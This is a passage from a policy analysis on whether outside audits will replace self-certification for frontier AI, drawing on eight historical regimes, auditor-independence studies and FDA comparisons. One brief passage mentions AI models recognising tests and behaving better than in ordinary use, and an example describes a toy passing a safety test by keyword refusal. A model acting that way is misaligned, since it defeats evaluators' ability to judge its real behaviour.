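Obernolte wants oversight to focus on the largest developers and most advanced models. Trahan's revised bill and its two rivals also respond to events since June. If the government is already influencing releases, a statute could at least make it publish its criteria and let companies appeal. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, paired with required disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

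Opponents worry about delays and foreign competition. RANE warns that limits on releases and exports could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. Trump likewise rejected "overly burdensome regulation" in his June order, although his administration has restricted releases more directly than any state has. These objections apply most to the MONITOR Act, which would make every advanced model wait for a decision even if it posed little danger. An understaffed regulator would create a queue, as Europe's notified bodies did. A licensing office could also be as open to political pressure as the present informal system, though published rules would make misuse easier to prove.

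Anthropic's draft would protect companies better against a hostile president, because officials would have to convince a judge. Anthropic has reason to want that protection, since the Pentagon has tried to label it a risk to the military's supply chain and the Commerce Department took its models off the market. But the draft would require officials to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, which would be very hard. Anthropic has admitted that it often cannot tell whether its own models have crossed a danger threshold, and the government has less information than Anthropic does.

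Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, and that passing a weak law now could prevent a stronger one later. The history of US food law supports the second point, since people are still arguing over an exemption for food ingredients that Congress wrote in 1958. In November, Anthropic's chief executive called for stronger legislation than the draft.

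None of the proposals is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, three days after the companies' deadline for hiring auditors. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

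## What decided whether self-certification ended

Outside checks have replaced self-certification, or are replacing it, in only two of the eight regimes: British fertility clinics and European laboratory tests. In both, a legislature wrote the outside check into law, so no minister or agency could drop it alone. This explanation is partly circular, because writing the check into law is most of what replacement means. It is harder to explain why those legislatures acted when others did not, and why some planned checks survived until they took effect.

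The first table shows how each regime was meant to end and what happened.

| Regime | Ending so far | Years | Automatic or discretionary end | Who was to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British fertility clinics | Replaced | About 6, from 1985 | Discretionary: ministers promised a Bill | A new regulator, the HFEA |
| Recombinant DNA work in American companies | Entrenched | 50, continuing | Discretionary | Nobody, after the bills failed |
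| American food ingredients | Made permanent in 2016; compulsory notices proposed in 2026 | 68, continuing | Discretionary | The FDA, with disputed powers |
| Light-sport aircraft | Extended to larger aircraft | 22, continuing | No end planned | Nobody |
| Private spaceflight | Ban on passenger-safety rules prolonged | 22, continuing | Automatic, but Congress has moved the date at least seven times | The FAA, once the ban ends |
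| Online privacy | Entrenched in the United States; annulled twice and rebuilt for European data | 28, continuing | Discretionary | An agency, under a law Congress never passed |
| European laboratory tests | Replacement under way | 31 by the last deadline | Automatic since 2017, but lawmakers have moved the dates twice | Notified bodies |
| American defence contractors | Outside audits suspended | 10, continuing | Automatic, but the Pentagon cancelled the date | Private audit firms |

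The second table covers the pressures on each regime.

| Regime | Assessor capacity | Industry's interest | Shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| British fertility clinics | Enough: one body for 157 centres | Researchers wanted a law | A Bill to ban embryo research |
| Recombinant DNA work in American companies | Untested | Many scientists opposed strict licensing | None |
| American food ingredients | Short: the FDA often answered late | Companies could sell without review | Cyclamates in 1969, tara flour in 2022 |
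| Light-sport aircraft | Short: the FAA audits if it has the resources | Makers avoided costly design approval | Structural failures of the Zodiac |
| Private spaceflight | Untested | Companies wanted to keep the ban | SpaceShipTwo crash in 2014 |
| Online privacy | Seal programmes, one with a backlog | Companies preferred seals to a law | Court rulings in 2015 and 2020 |
| European laboratory tests | Short: six notified bodies for 24,300 tests in 2021 | Makers wanted more time | Faulty implants, in a related industry |
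| American defence contractors | Short: 92 firms for 80,000 contractors | Contractors disliked the cost; audit firms wanted the work | None, but critical official reviews |

### Fixed dates

Three of the regimes were set to end automatically, but none ended on its original date. Outside checks have fully replaced only one regime, and it had no end date.

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007), a study of laws that limit their own duration, makes this less surprising. The only difference between a temporary law and a permanent one is that the temporary law expires if legislators do nothing, and Gersen argues that this could make a policy either more or less likely to continue. A temporary law is usually easier to pass the first time, but its supporters have to win again at renewal. For example, Congress let its 1994 ban on certain assault weapons lapse after ten years, but in 2006 it renewed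 most of the expiring parts of the Patriot Act, the counter-terrorism law of 2001.

Gersen also gives a simple way to value such a law. If a rule is worth v a year to the companies that benefit from it, and they value each year's benefit at a fraction δ of the previous year's, a permanent rule is worth v/(1 − δ) to them today. With δ at 0.9, a permanent rule is worth 10v and an eight-year rule about 5.7v. On these assumptions, space companies that got an eight-year ban on passenger-safety rules would have received 57% of the value of a permanent ban, and they had good reason to lobby for an extension when it expired.

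The spaceflight date was also weak because no rule will take effect automatically when it arrives. The FAA will only become free to write rules. Under the European deadlines, by contrast, a test without a certificate would have had to leave the market unless lawmakers intervened. By 2024, they were attaching conditions when they did, such as an application to a notified body.

The Pentagon's date would also have imposed a duty, but the department had set the date itself and could cancel it by memo. So it matters what happens if no one acts and how many people have to agree to a change.

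Researchers disagree about whether sunset clauses improve lawmaking. Kysar (2011) argues that they tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Fagan and Faure (2012), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars*, accept this for tax law but think Kysar applies it too broadly. Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, summarises a 2025 study of American states, which found that sunset laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and lawmakers must actively choose renewal. Few space companies can find that threat credible after seven extensions.

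### Too few assessors

The European and American audit schemes both lacked assessors, and there is no reason to think the shortage was less severe in Europe. But Europe only postponed its checks, while the Pentagon suspended its own indefinitely.

The most likely explanation is that the requirement came from legislation in Europe but from the Pentagon's own rules in the United States. Political priorities also differed, because the Pentagon was trying to recruit suppliers quickly and saw audits as an obstacle.

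A shortage of assessors therefore creates pressure for delay, and the law affects how much delay officials can allow. But an industry small enough to inspect does not always get outside checks, as the American fertility clinics show.

### What the industry stood to lose

The industry's interest matches the outcome in more of the cases. Self-certification usually survived where companies or practitioners were content with it. In Britain, embryo researchers wanted a statute and got one in about six years.

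Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, theorize that firms can prevent regulation by voluntarily restraining themselves just enough that consumers don't find it worthwhile to spend time and money campaigning for a law. Suppose a law would be worth $10 million to consumers and a campaign would cost them $4 million. If firms volunteer changes worth $7 million, the law would add only $3 million, so consumers don't campaign.

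The theory predicts that firms will do more voluntarily as the threat of a law grows, and that the law will then often not be passed. Maxwell and colleagues tested the first part with data on toxic chemicals, measuring the threat by membership of conservation groups. They found that a greater threat led firms to release less. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* tested the second part experimentally, by showing voters, activists and government officials examples of voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes reduced all three groups' support for strict regulation, especially when every company in the industry had joined.

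American websites behaved much as the theory predicts. While the FTC was threatening to ask for a law, they posted more privacy notices, but most did not adopt the more demanding protections, and Congress never passed the law. This need not be bad for the public, since Maxwell and colleagues also set out conditions under which voluntary restraint leaves nobody worse off, because it provides some of the benefit of a law without a political fight. But a privacy notice did little to protect users if nobody checked whether the website obeyed it.

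The British clinics are the clearest exception. Their profession set up a voluntary authority under political pressure, as the theory would predict, but the authority then supported its own replacement. British researchers wanted a law to protect them from a ban, whereas the theory assumes that firms prefer self-regulation to a law.

Some companies also want regulation for commercial reasons. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes how the chemical industry's trade association used voluntary measures to discourage new rules, while the chemical company DuPont encouraged rules that raised its rivals' costs. Biotechnology firms in Cambridge, Massachusetts, preferred a local ordinance to the uncertainty of having none. Firms therefore differ in whether they oppose outside checks, depending on what each thinks will happen without them.

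### Accidents, scandals and court rulings

Disasters did not always end self-certification. Light-sport aircraft broke up in flight, a test pilot died in SpaceShipTwo, and hundreds of people reported illness after eating tara flour, but none of these events led to compulsory outside assessment.

Scandals had more effect in Europe, where faulty breast implants and hip replacements helped bring stricter rules for laboratory tests as well. By contrast, the European court's rulings against two privacy agreements did not provide a stricter system, and negotiators revised the existing arrangement.

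A shock seems to help most when lawmakers already have a replacement ready. The British case suggests an accident isn't necessary, since Parliament acted without one. It had the Warnock committee's plan, a working voluntary body to copy and an unresolved dispute about embryo research.

### How a temporary arrangement becomes harder to replace

Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) explains why an arrangement can become harder to replace the longer it lasts. In a process with increasing returns, each step along a path makes the next step along it more likely, because the alternatives become relatively less attractive.

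Pierson illustrates this with an urn containing one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and drawing a black ball next would bring red back to 50%. Once the urn holds 667 red balls and 333 black ones, drawing a black ball lowers the share of red only from 66.7% to 66.6%. Early draws, which are largely luck, therefore affect the mix far more than later ones.

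Four features produce this effect in technologies and institutions:

- Large set-up costs make people want to keep using what they have already paid for.
- People learn to use a system better the longer they have it.
- A system becomes more useful as others adopt it.
- People back the option they expect to win, which helps it to win.

Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to increasing returns because competition rarely removes bad institutions, politicians often have short time horizons, and many political systems make existing rules hard to change.

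The theory predicts that self-certification will be easiest to replace early on. The British regime, which lasted about six years, fits this prediction. So does the American food exemption, which dates from 1958. Companies have since used it to bring ingredients to market, and consultants have built businesses on judging them. If 3,000 unreported ingredients are now on sale, requiring a full review of each one would cost far more than in 1960.

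The European directive fits the increasing-returns explanation less well, since lawmakers replaced it even though it had lasted more than 23 years and covered some 40,000 tests. Increasing returns do help to explain why the change has been so slow, because thousands of makers had organised their work around self-declaration.

Extensions can prolong a shortage of assessors, because audit firms that expect another delay have little reason to hire. This also fits the fourth feature.

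Policy drift is a different explanation that doesn't require anyone to become attached to the old rules. A rule drifts when it stays formally the same but its effects change because the world around it has changed. Hacker (2004) developed the idea in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* to explain how American social programmes could survive but protect people less well. Galvin and Hacker use the term only for rules that stay fixed on paper, although they note that drift can overlap with officials' reinterpretation of ambiguous rules. Drift should be most common where politics is deadlocked, because people who like the new effects need only block reform.

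The food exemption drifted from its original use. Congress wrote it for substances such as vinegar and baking powder, but companies later applied the same wording to newly developed ingredients. The recombinant DNA guidelines drifted too. They were a condition of federal grants, so they covered less of the field as private companies grew. Rules that successfully replace self-certification can also drift. Britain's fertility law still licenses physical premises, although online companies now arrange much of a patient's treatment.

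Drift does not explain the other American regimes nearly as well. Congress repeatedly voted to extend the spaceflight ban, the FAA deliberately widened its aircraft rule, and the Pentagon withdrew a plan that was about to take effect. Somebody argued for each of these decisions. Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2015) point out in *Reassessing Policy Drift* that drift is difficult to prove because inaction is hard to see. A historian has to show that a rule's effects changed and that someone could have updated the rule but did not.

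### What eight cases cannot separate

Both regimes that moved to outside checks are European, and all six that did not are wholly or partly American. Differences between political systems could therefore explain the whole pattern without most of the factors in the tables. Farrell (2005) notes in *Layering and Drift*, a commentary on Hacker's work, that the United States has so many points where someone can block a change that large reforms are extremely difficult. In Britain, a government with a majority can usually pass its bills.

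The political system cannot be the whole explanation, since Congress has imposed outside checks on other products. It required approval of food additives in the same 1958 law that exempted some ingredients, and it now requires outside laboratories to test children's bicycle helmets. But there is no way to measure from the eight cases how much the political system contributed.

The eight cases also cannot show which factors matter in combination. The five factors are assessor capacity, industry's interest, shocks, the type of ending and the existence of a successor body. Even if each had only two possible values, there would be 32 combinations, and eight cases can cover at most a quarter of them. Only one regime was fully replaced, so everything distinctive about British fertility clinics in the 1980s looks like a possible cause of replacement. Two of the endings could also still change, because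 European lawmakers may soften the rules for laboratory tests and the Pentagon may bring back some of its audits.

### Whether outside certification improved chemical plants

Outside checks are worth having only if they improve what companies do. The American chemical industry provides unusually good evidence on this because the government has long collected data on its pollution. The industry's trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

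Members had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required a company to reduce its waste but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

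King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than other companies did. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, but that comparison relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The safest conclusion is that membership brought no visible improvement. Total emissions across the industry, weighted for toxicity, still fell by nearly half, so self-regulation was not preventing progress.

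Dirtier companies had more reason to join, which could make the programme look worse than it was. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate this from the programme's own effect, using data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They used influences on a company's decision to join that should not directly affect a particular plant's pollution, such as whether the company belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. In 2013 they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. An earlier draft had put the figure at 7–9% in several versions of the analysis. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its exact size, but even the direction depends on whether the chosen influences really were unrelated to pollution.

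The same economists found a more favourable result for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants and found that membership improved their accident record. One possible reason is that a company pays for much of the damage when its plant explodes, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. A company might therefore follow good advice about accidents without being forced to.

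From 2005, Responsible Care required members to get outside certification. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and that a government report credited King's work with Lenox for helping to improve Responsible Care.

Later studies did not find the expected benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, before and after certification became compulsory, and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. These results don't rule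 out small benefits, but they are evidence against the idea that adding an outside certifier is enough.

The content of the codes may be part of the explanation. If a code requires a company to have a programme for reducing waste, a certifier can honestly confirm that the programme exists even if waste has not fallen. King and Lenox also stressed penalties. They contrasted Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body. That body twice passed its own assessment of a member to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of the cases.

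### Auditors whom the audited firm pays

An outside auditor may also have a reason to be lenient if the firm it audits chooses and pays it. Reporting bad news may lose the auditor that client, and a reputation for leniency may attract new ones. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when those incentives change.

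The Indian state of Gujarat had required certain polluting plants to hire private environmental auditors since 1996. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for a false report. The regulator could close a plant that broke the rules. But auditors competed hard on price. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

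The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
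- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. The new system cut the rate of false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The same audit firms reported more truthfully under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest firms.

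Plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties from the regulator. Unlike Responsible Care, the Gujarat system had auditors measure the pollution itself and send the results to an authority that could punish the plant.

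Duflo and colleagues changed four things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They expected the parts to depend on one another. For instance, a plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the measurements, and an auditor paid less than the work cost could not do it properly. The central pool used money raised for the study, so the experiment did not test whether plants would willingly pay into one. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objects that the old system was too weak to be a fair comparison, and that some Indian states already assigned independent auditors to small public works. But firms in many countries choose and pay their own auditors, so a comparison with that arrangement is useful even if the result seems obvious.

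Gujarat's regulator later adopted part of the new system. 3ie, which helped to fund the study, dates the revised scheme to January 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the scheme requires random assignment of auditors and a second check of their work. No published study appears to have replicated the full experiment in another country or industry.

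The conflict of interest in Gujarat also exists in several of the eight regimes. European test makers choose and pay their notified bodies, and American defence contractors hire their own audit firms. TRUSTe depended on fees from the websites it certified, and food companies or their consultants picked the experts who judged their ingredients. But British fertility clinics cannot choose a more lenient inspector, because one public regulator issues all the licences.

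A shortage of assessors may temporarily hide this problem. A notified body with a long queue can easily replace a lost customer, so it has less reason to be lenient. As more assessors enter the market, makers will find it easier to shop around. Regulators who expand capacity will therefore have more need to control who assigns the assessors and who pays them.

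## How far these histories apply to frontier AI

A simple argument from these histories predicts that frontier AI developers will go on certifying themselves:

1. Interim self-certification persists unless it has a successor with a start date and the money to begin work.
2. The developers' safety frameworks have no such successor.
3. So self-certification will persist in frontier AI.

The first premise is too strong. Britain replaced its voluntary licensing of fertility clinics although nobody had set a date for doing so, while the Pentagon set a date for auditing its contractors and then cancelled it. The eight cases better support a weaker premise, that self-certification tends to persist until a legislature requires an outside check and some organization has the staff to carry it out. They can't show how strong that tendency is, because they were chosen partly for how they ended. The second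 premise is harder to defend now than it was at the start of 2026.

### Whether the 2026 laws have overtaken the argument

The Illinois Act will replace self-certification with annual outside audits from January 2028. But developers will still write the frameworks, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the bill. The roles were reversed under the 1998 helmet rule, when the government chose the height of the drop test and the makers ran it.

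Congress could still override the Illinois date. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a bipartisan House draft from June that would have suspended state AI laws for three years. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would also have overridden them. Congress might have kept extending a three-year suspension, as it has the ban on spaceflight rules, though the House draft included a federal framework. The three main federal proposals now leave stronger state laws in place, but Anthropic's draft would override some of those laws.

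Even supporters of the Illinois Act treat it partly as a stand-in for federal law. Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

In Europe, the AI Act has already brought a partial replacement, because its duties bind developers but leave them most of the checking.

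The White House accord's deadlines are the nearest but also the weakest. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". A memo was enough to stop the Pentagon's audits, even though they were in federal regulations.

The SAFE AI Act would go much further. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast a developer's models improve. However, Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of the checks would not start until about July 2028.

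The argument's conclusion therefore holds better for writing standards than for checking compliance with them. American developers will probably keep writing their own standards for some years, because no law in force gives that job to anyone else, but they are less likely to remain the only ones who check whether those standards are met.

### Who would do the checking

Britain's fertility regulator could grant and revoke licences without consulting ministers. The nearest American equivalent for AI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has no power to license models. It is a division of the Commerce Department and is supposed to be independent, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about its independence.

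Several politicians want the government to do more of the testing, including Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes her plan. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the president's June order, argues against accepting high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The public would also have to take an unpublished government test largely on faith.

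Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly because they don't want a single institution to hold most of the power over AI. The reports about CAISSI support that worry. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched an institute in January 2026 to campaign for such audits, as Fortune (2026) reported. Some of his co-authors work for organisations that already assess AI models and could gain business from the proposal.

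With private auditors, firms again choose and pay the people who check them, which is the problem the Gujarat experiment exposed. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop developers shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. These safeguards would help, but they don't go as far as the random assignment and central payment that worked in Gujarat.

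The supply of auditors is hard to judge by counting firms, because the audits differ so much in depth. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance:

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice |
| 2 | See more confidential information and assess risks across the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
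| 3 | Take less on trust and examine the company's systems and processes more fully | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Few assessments reached even the first level. In December 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access ordinary users have. They usually worked under confidential contracts and assessed each model once, though the companies kept changing the models afterward. METR's later work at Anthropic went deeper, but it involved only one well-qualified evaluator and one company, which is too few to establish a profession.

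The Pentagon had too few audit firms for 80,000 contractors. Frontier AI has only a handful of large developers to audit, but almost nobody has audited one thoroughly. Six companies now have until 31 December to hire an auditor. They may all approach the same few specialists, or turn to large accounting firms that know more about audits than about AI.

States have started to build up the auditing profession before most of the work arrives, which Europe and the Pentagon did not manage to do. According to the Transparency Coalition, Virginia has told a state commission to recommend a licensing scheme for auditors. California has adopted a revised SB 813, under which working groups will develop standards for auditors. It has also adopted AB 1405, which bars anyone not registered with the state from offering AI audits. A registry could keep out incompetent auditors, but it doesn't train anyone,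 and it could reduce the supply of auditors at first.

### What the tests can show

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, doubt that regulators can test AI as they test cars. Because force equals mass times acceleration, a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 56 km/h will probably protect them in slower crashes too. Regulators can therefore learn about many future accidents from one test. Nobody has a comparable theory for deep learning, the method behind current AI models.

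Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. Suppose every dangerous request in the regulator's test contains the word "help", and no safe one does. The toy could pass by refusing anything with that word in it, and then tell a child how to build a bomb if the child asked without using it. They conclude that humans should have to approve what AI does in high-risk uses, and that sellers of low-risk products should warn users about failures they cannot prevent.

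This is a good argument against treating a passed test as a guarantee. But regulators rarely have guarantees, and Stanovsky and colleagues accept that approved drugs sometimes have side effects nobody can explain. A test can reveal a danger even when it can't rule one out. If a model helps an amateur make a weapon in a controlled trial, a regulator can act without knowing why the model did so.

Much of an auditor's work would not involve the model's behaviour. For example, discovering that Anthropic's weapons filters were off for contractors did not require a theory of deep learning. Brundage makes a related case for auditing whole companies instead of single models in an interview in *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026).

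A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. This weakens the evidence no matter who runs the test, so it is a reason to give outside assessors access to more than the model's answers, not to prefer the developer's word.

### Standards that are too rigid or too vague

Opponents of early regulation fear that a law would make poor tests permanent. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a famous precedent. In 1865 the British Parliament required someone carrying a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle, and limited speeds to four miles per hour on open roads and two in towns. MPs had steam engines of up to 14 tons in mind, but the law also applied to the one-ton motor cars that came later. Parliament did not scrap the restrictions until 1896.

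American steamboat law had the opposite fault. An 1838 act told inspectors to make sure that boilers and hulls were sound but did not define "sound", so standards varied between inspectors. Congress wrote detailed rules for boilers in 1852 but left local officials to enforce them. In 1865 the boilers of the overloaded *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, and probably more than 1,700 people died. Congress created a central inspection service in 1871.

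California's AI law could suffer from both faults. Its threshold of 10^26 computing operations is precise but may date quickly. Lindsey notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 needed about 3% of that amount, yet did better on one benchmark than frontier models released only a few months earlier. The duty to publish a safety framework is more like the Act of 1838. It is loose enough not to go out of date, but it leaves the developer to decide most of what it means.

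Fast AI progress makes standards harder to write for everyone, including developers such as Anthropic, which has often revised its own policy. It is therefore a weak argument for leaving standards to developers, and a better one for letting an agency update the tests without new legislation, as the British fertility regulator can do with its code of practice. Duties to keep records and report incidents should also stay useful for longer than a list of tests.

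### What developers know and what they want

Outside assessors will often have to rely on what developers tell them about their models, but METR still found mistakes in Anthropic's February risk report. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning against regulators deferring too much to a manufacturer under commercial pressure.

The small number of developers should make oversight easier. Carpenter and Ezell suggest in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that government approval of products may even depend on an industry having few firms. Training a frontier model also takes huge data centres, so the companies that supply the computing power could report large projects to a regulator. But a small industry can still escape inspection, as American fertility clinics mostly have. And if auditors have only six large clients, losing one would hurt them financially. The same risk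 was part of the problem with the auditors of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

Outside rules also miss some developers. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable hardware can modify it, and there may be no organisation to inspect. Foreign developers may work under weaker laws or none. Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement would matter more for AI than for medicines, since harm from AI could spread across borders. They add that differences between countries don't always lower standards, since Europe once had looser drug rules than the United States and moved towards the American ones.

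These gaps limit what any regulator can achieve, but they don't justify letting the largest developers check themselves. The gaps would justify it if outside checks delayed those developers enough for uninspected rivals to overtake them. Requiring approval before each release might cause that much delay, but an annual audit probably would not.

The industry's own interest mattered a great deal in the eight earlier regimes, and AI companies do not all want the same thing. Lindsey recounts how technology firms and trade associations fought California's SB 1047 in 2024. Under that pressure, legislators removed a clause that would have covered models matching the largest ones with less computing power. More than 140 start-ups signed a letter from Y Combinator, an investor in young companies, warning that a threshold based on computing power might not capture future risks. It was fair to criticize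 the threshold, but removing the clause had made it worse.

Larger companies may come to want a law. America's biggest meatpackers first opposed federal inspection in 1906, then supported it once scandal had damaged public trust, on condition that taxpayers paid. AI developers have a reason closer to that of the British embryo researchers, who feared a ban. A statute could protect developers from sudden government restrictions like those of June 2026. A law written mainly for that purpose would not have to include strong outside checks, though the Act that protected the British researchers did make unlicensed work a crime.

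### Which comparisons scholars accept

Stanovsky and colleagues reject comparisons with cars and drugs, while Lindsey defends drawing lessons from the industrial era. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (*Catastrophic Liability*, 2025) sort writers who borrow from other industries into three groups. Some think AI developers can adopt existing safety controls with minor changes. Others have applied methods from aviation and medical devices to AI and found that the methods reveal real hazards but work well only with continuous monitoring after release. A third group, which includes Kierans and colleagues, would choose a different tool for each kind of harm.

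They take one such tool from nuclear power, where a 1957 law limits what American operators must pay after an accident. They suggest offering AI developers a similar limit in return for certification. That would give companies a reason to volunteer but, like the legal protection in the 2025 version of SB 813, it would also make an easily obtained certificate more valuable.

Their point about ordinary negligence law is more promising. In 1932, an American court held a tugboat's owner responsible for not carrying a working radio, even though most tugs had none. A court could similarly find an AI developer negligent for ignoring a reasonable safety standard that no statute required. This could strengthen voluntary standards before Congress acts, although someone would have to suffer harm and sue first.

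### Where the comparison with drug approval fails

The most popular model for AI regulation is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for example, told Congress in 2023 that he would create something like it for AI. A company tests a new drug on animals and then on people in a series of trials. The FDA uses the results to decide whether the company may sell the drug, and often orders more studies afterwards. Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation, in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a firm may proceed.

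They examine the conditions that make it work for drugs and ask whether AI meets them:

| Condition | New drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear product to approve | A particular molecule | A model that its developer and others can keep changing |
| Known companies | Yes | Yes for the largest developers, less so for people who modify their models |
| Known harms | Mostly, such as liver damage | Some have never happened |
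| Visible testing | The company must register the drug before human trials | Developers decide most of what to test and disclose |
| Little danger before approval | A failed drug usually stays on the shelf | Someone could steal or misuse an unreleased model |

The third row shows a serious problem. Suppose a drug damages the liver of one patient in 1,000. A trial of 3,000 patients would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999^3000) of including at least one case, and doctors know what to look for. There is no similar sample of AI catastrophes. A regulator could test for abilities that might lead to one, but would have to guess how often those abilities would do so.

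Some of the other differences are less fixed than they look. The FDA can see drug trials largely because the law makes companies register them, and Congress could impose a similar requirement on AI developers. Drug approval also took decades to develop. The 1906 law only let officials act against bad drugs already on sale. Congress required approval before sale after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, and it required proof that a drug works in 1962. The system still has gaps. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008 but had completed only 26 of them five years later.

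A straight copy of the FDA would fail most clearly on the last row. A drug does little harm until patients take it, so the FDA can wait until a company wants to sell it. An AI developer can use a new model for its own research months before releasing it, and someone could steal it during that time. A regulator that only approved releases would act too late to address either risk. The SAFE AI Act deals with part of this by having government evaluators test models before a company uses them internally, which is earlier than companies would share them under the White House's voluntary framework.
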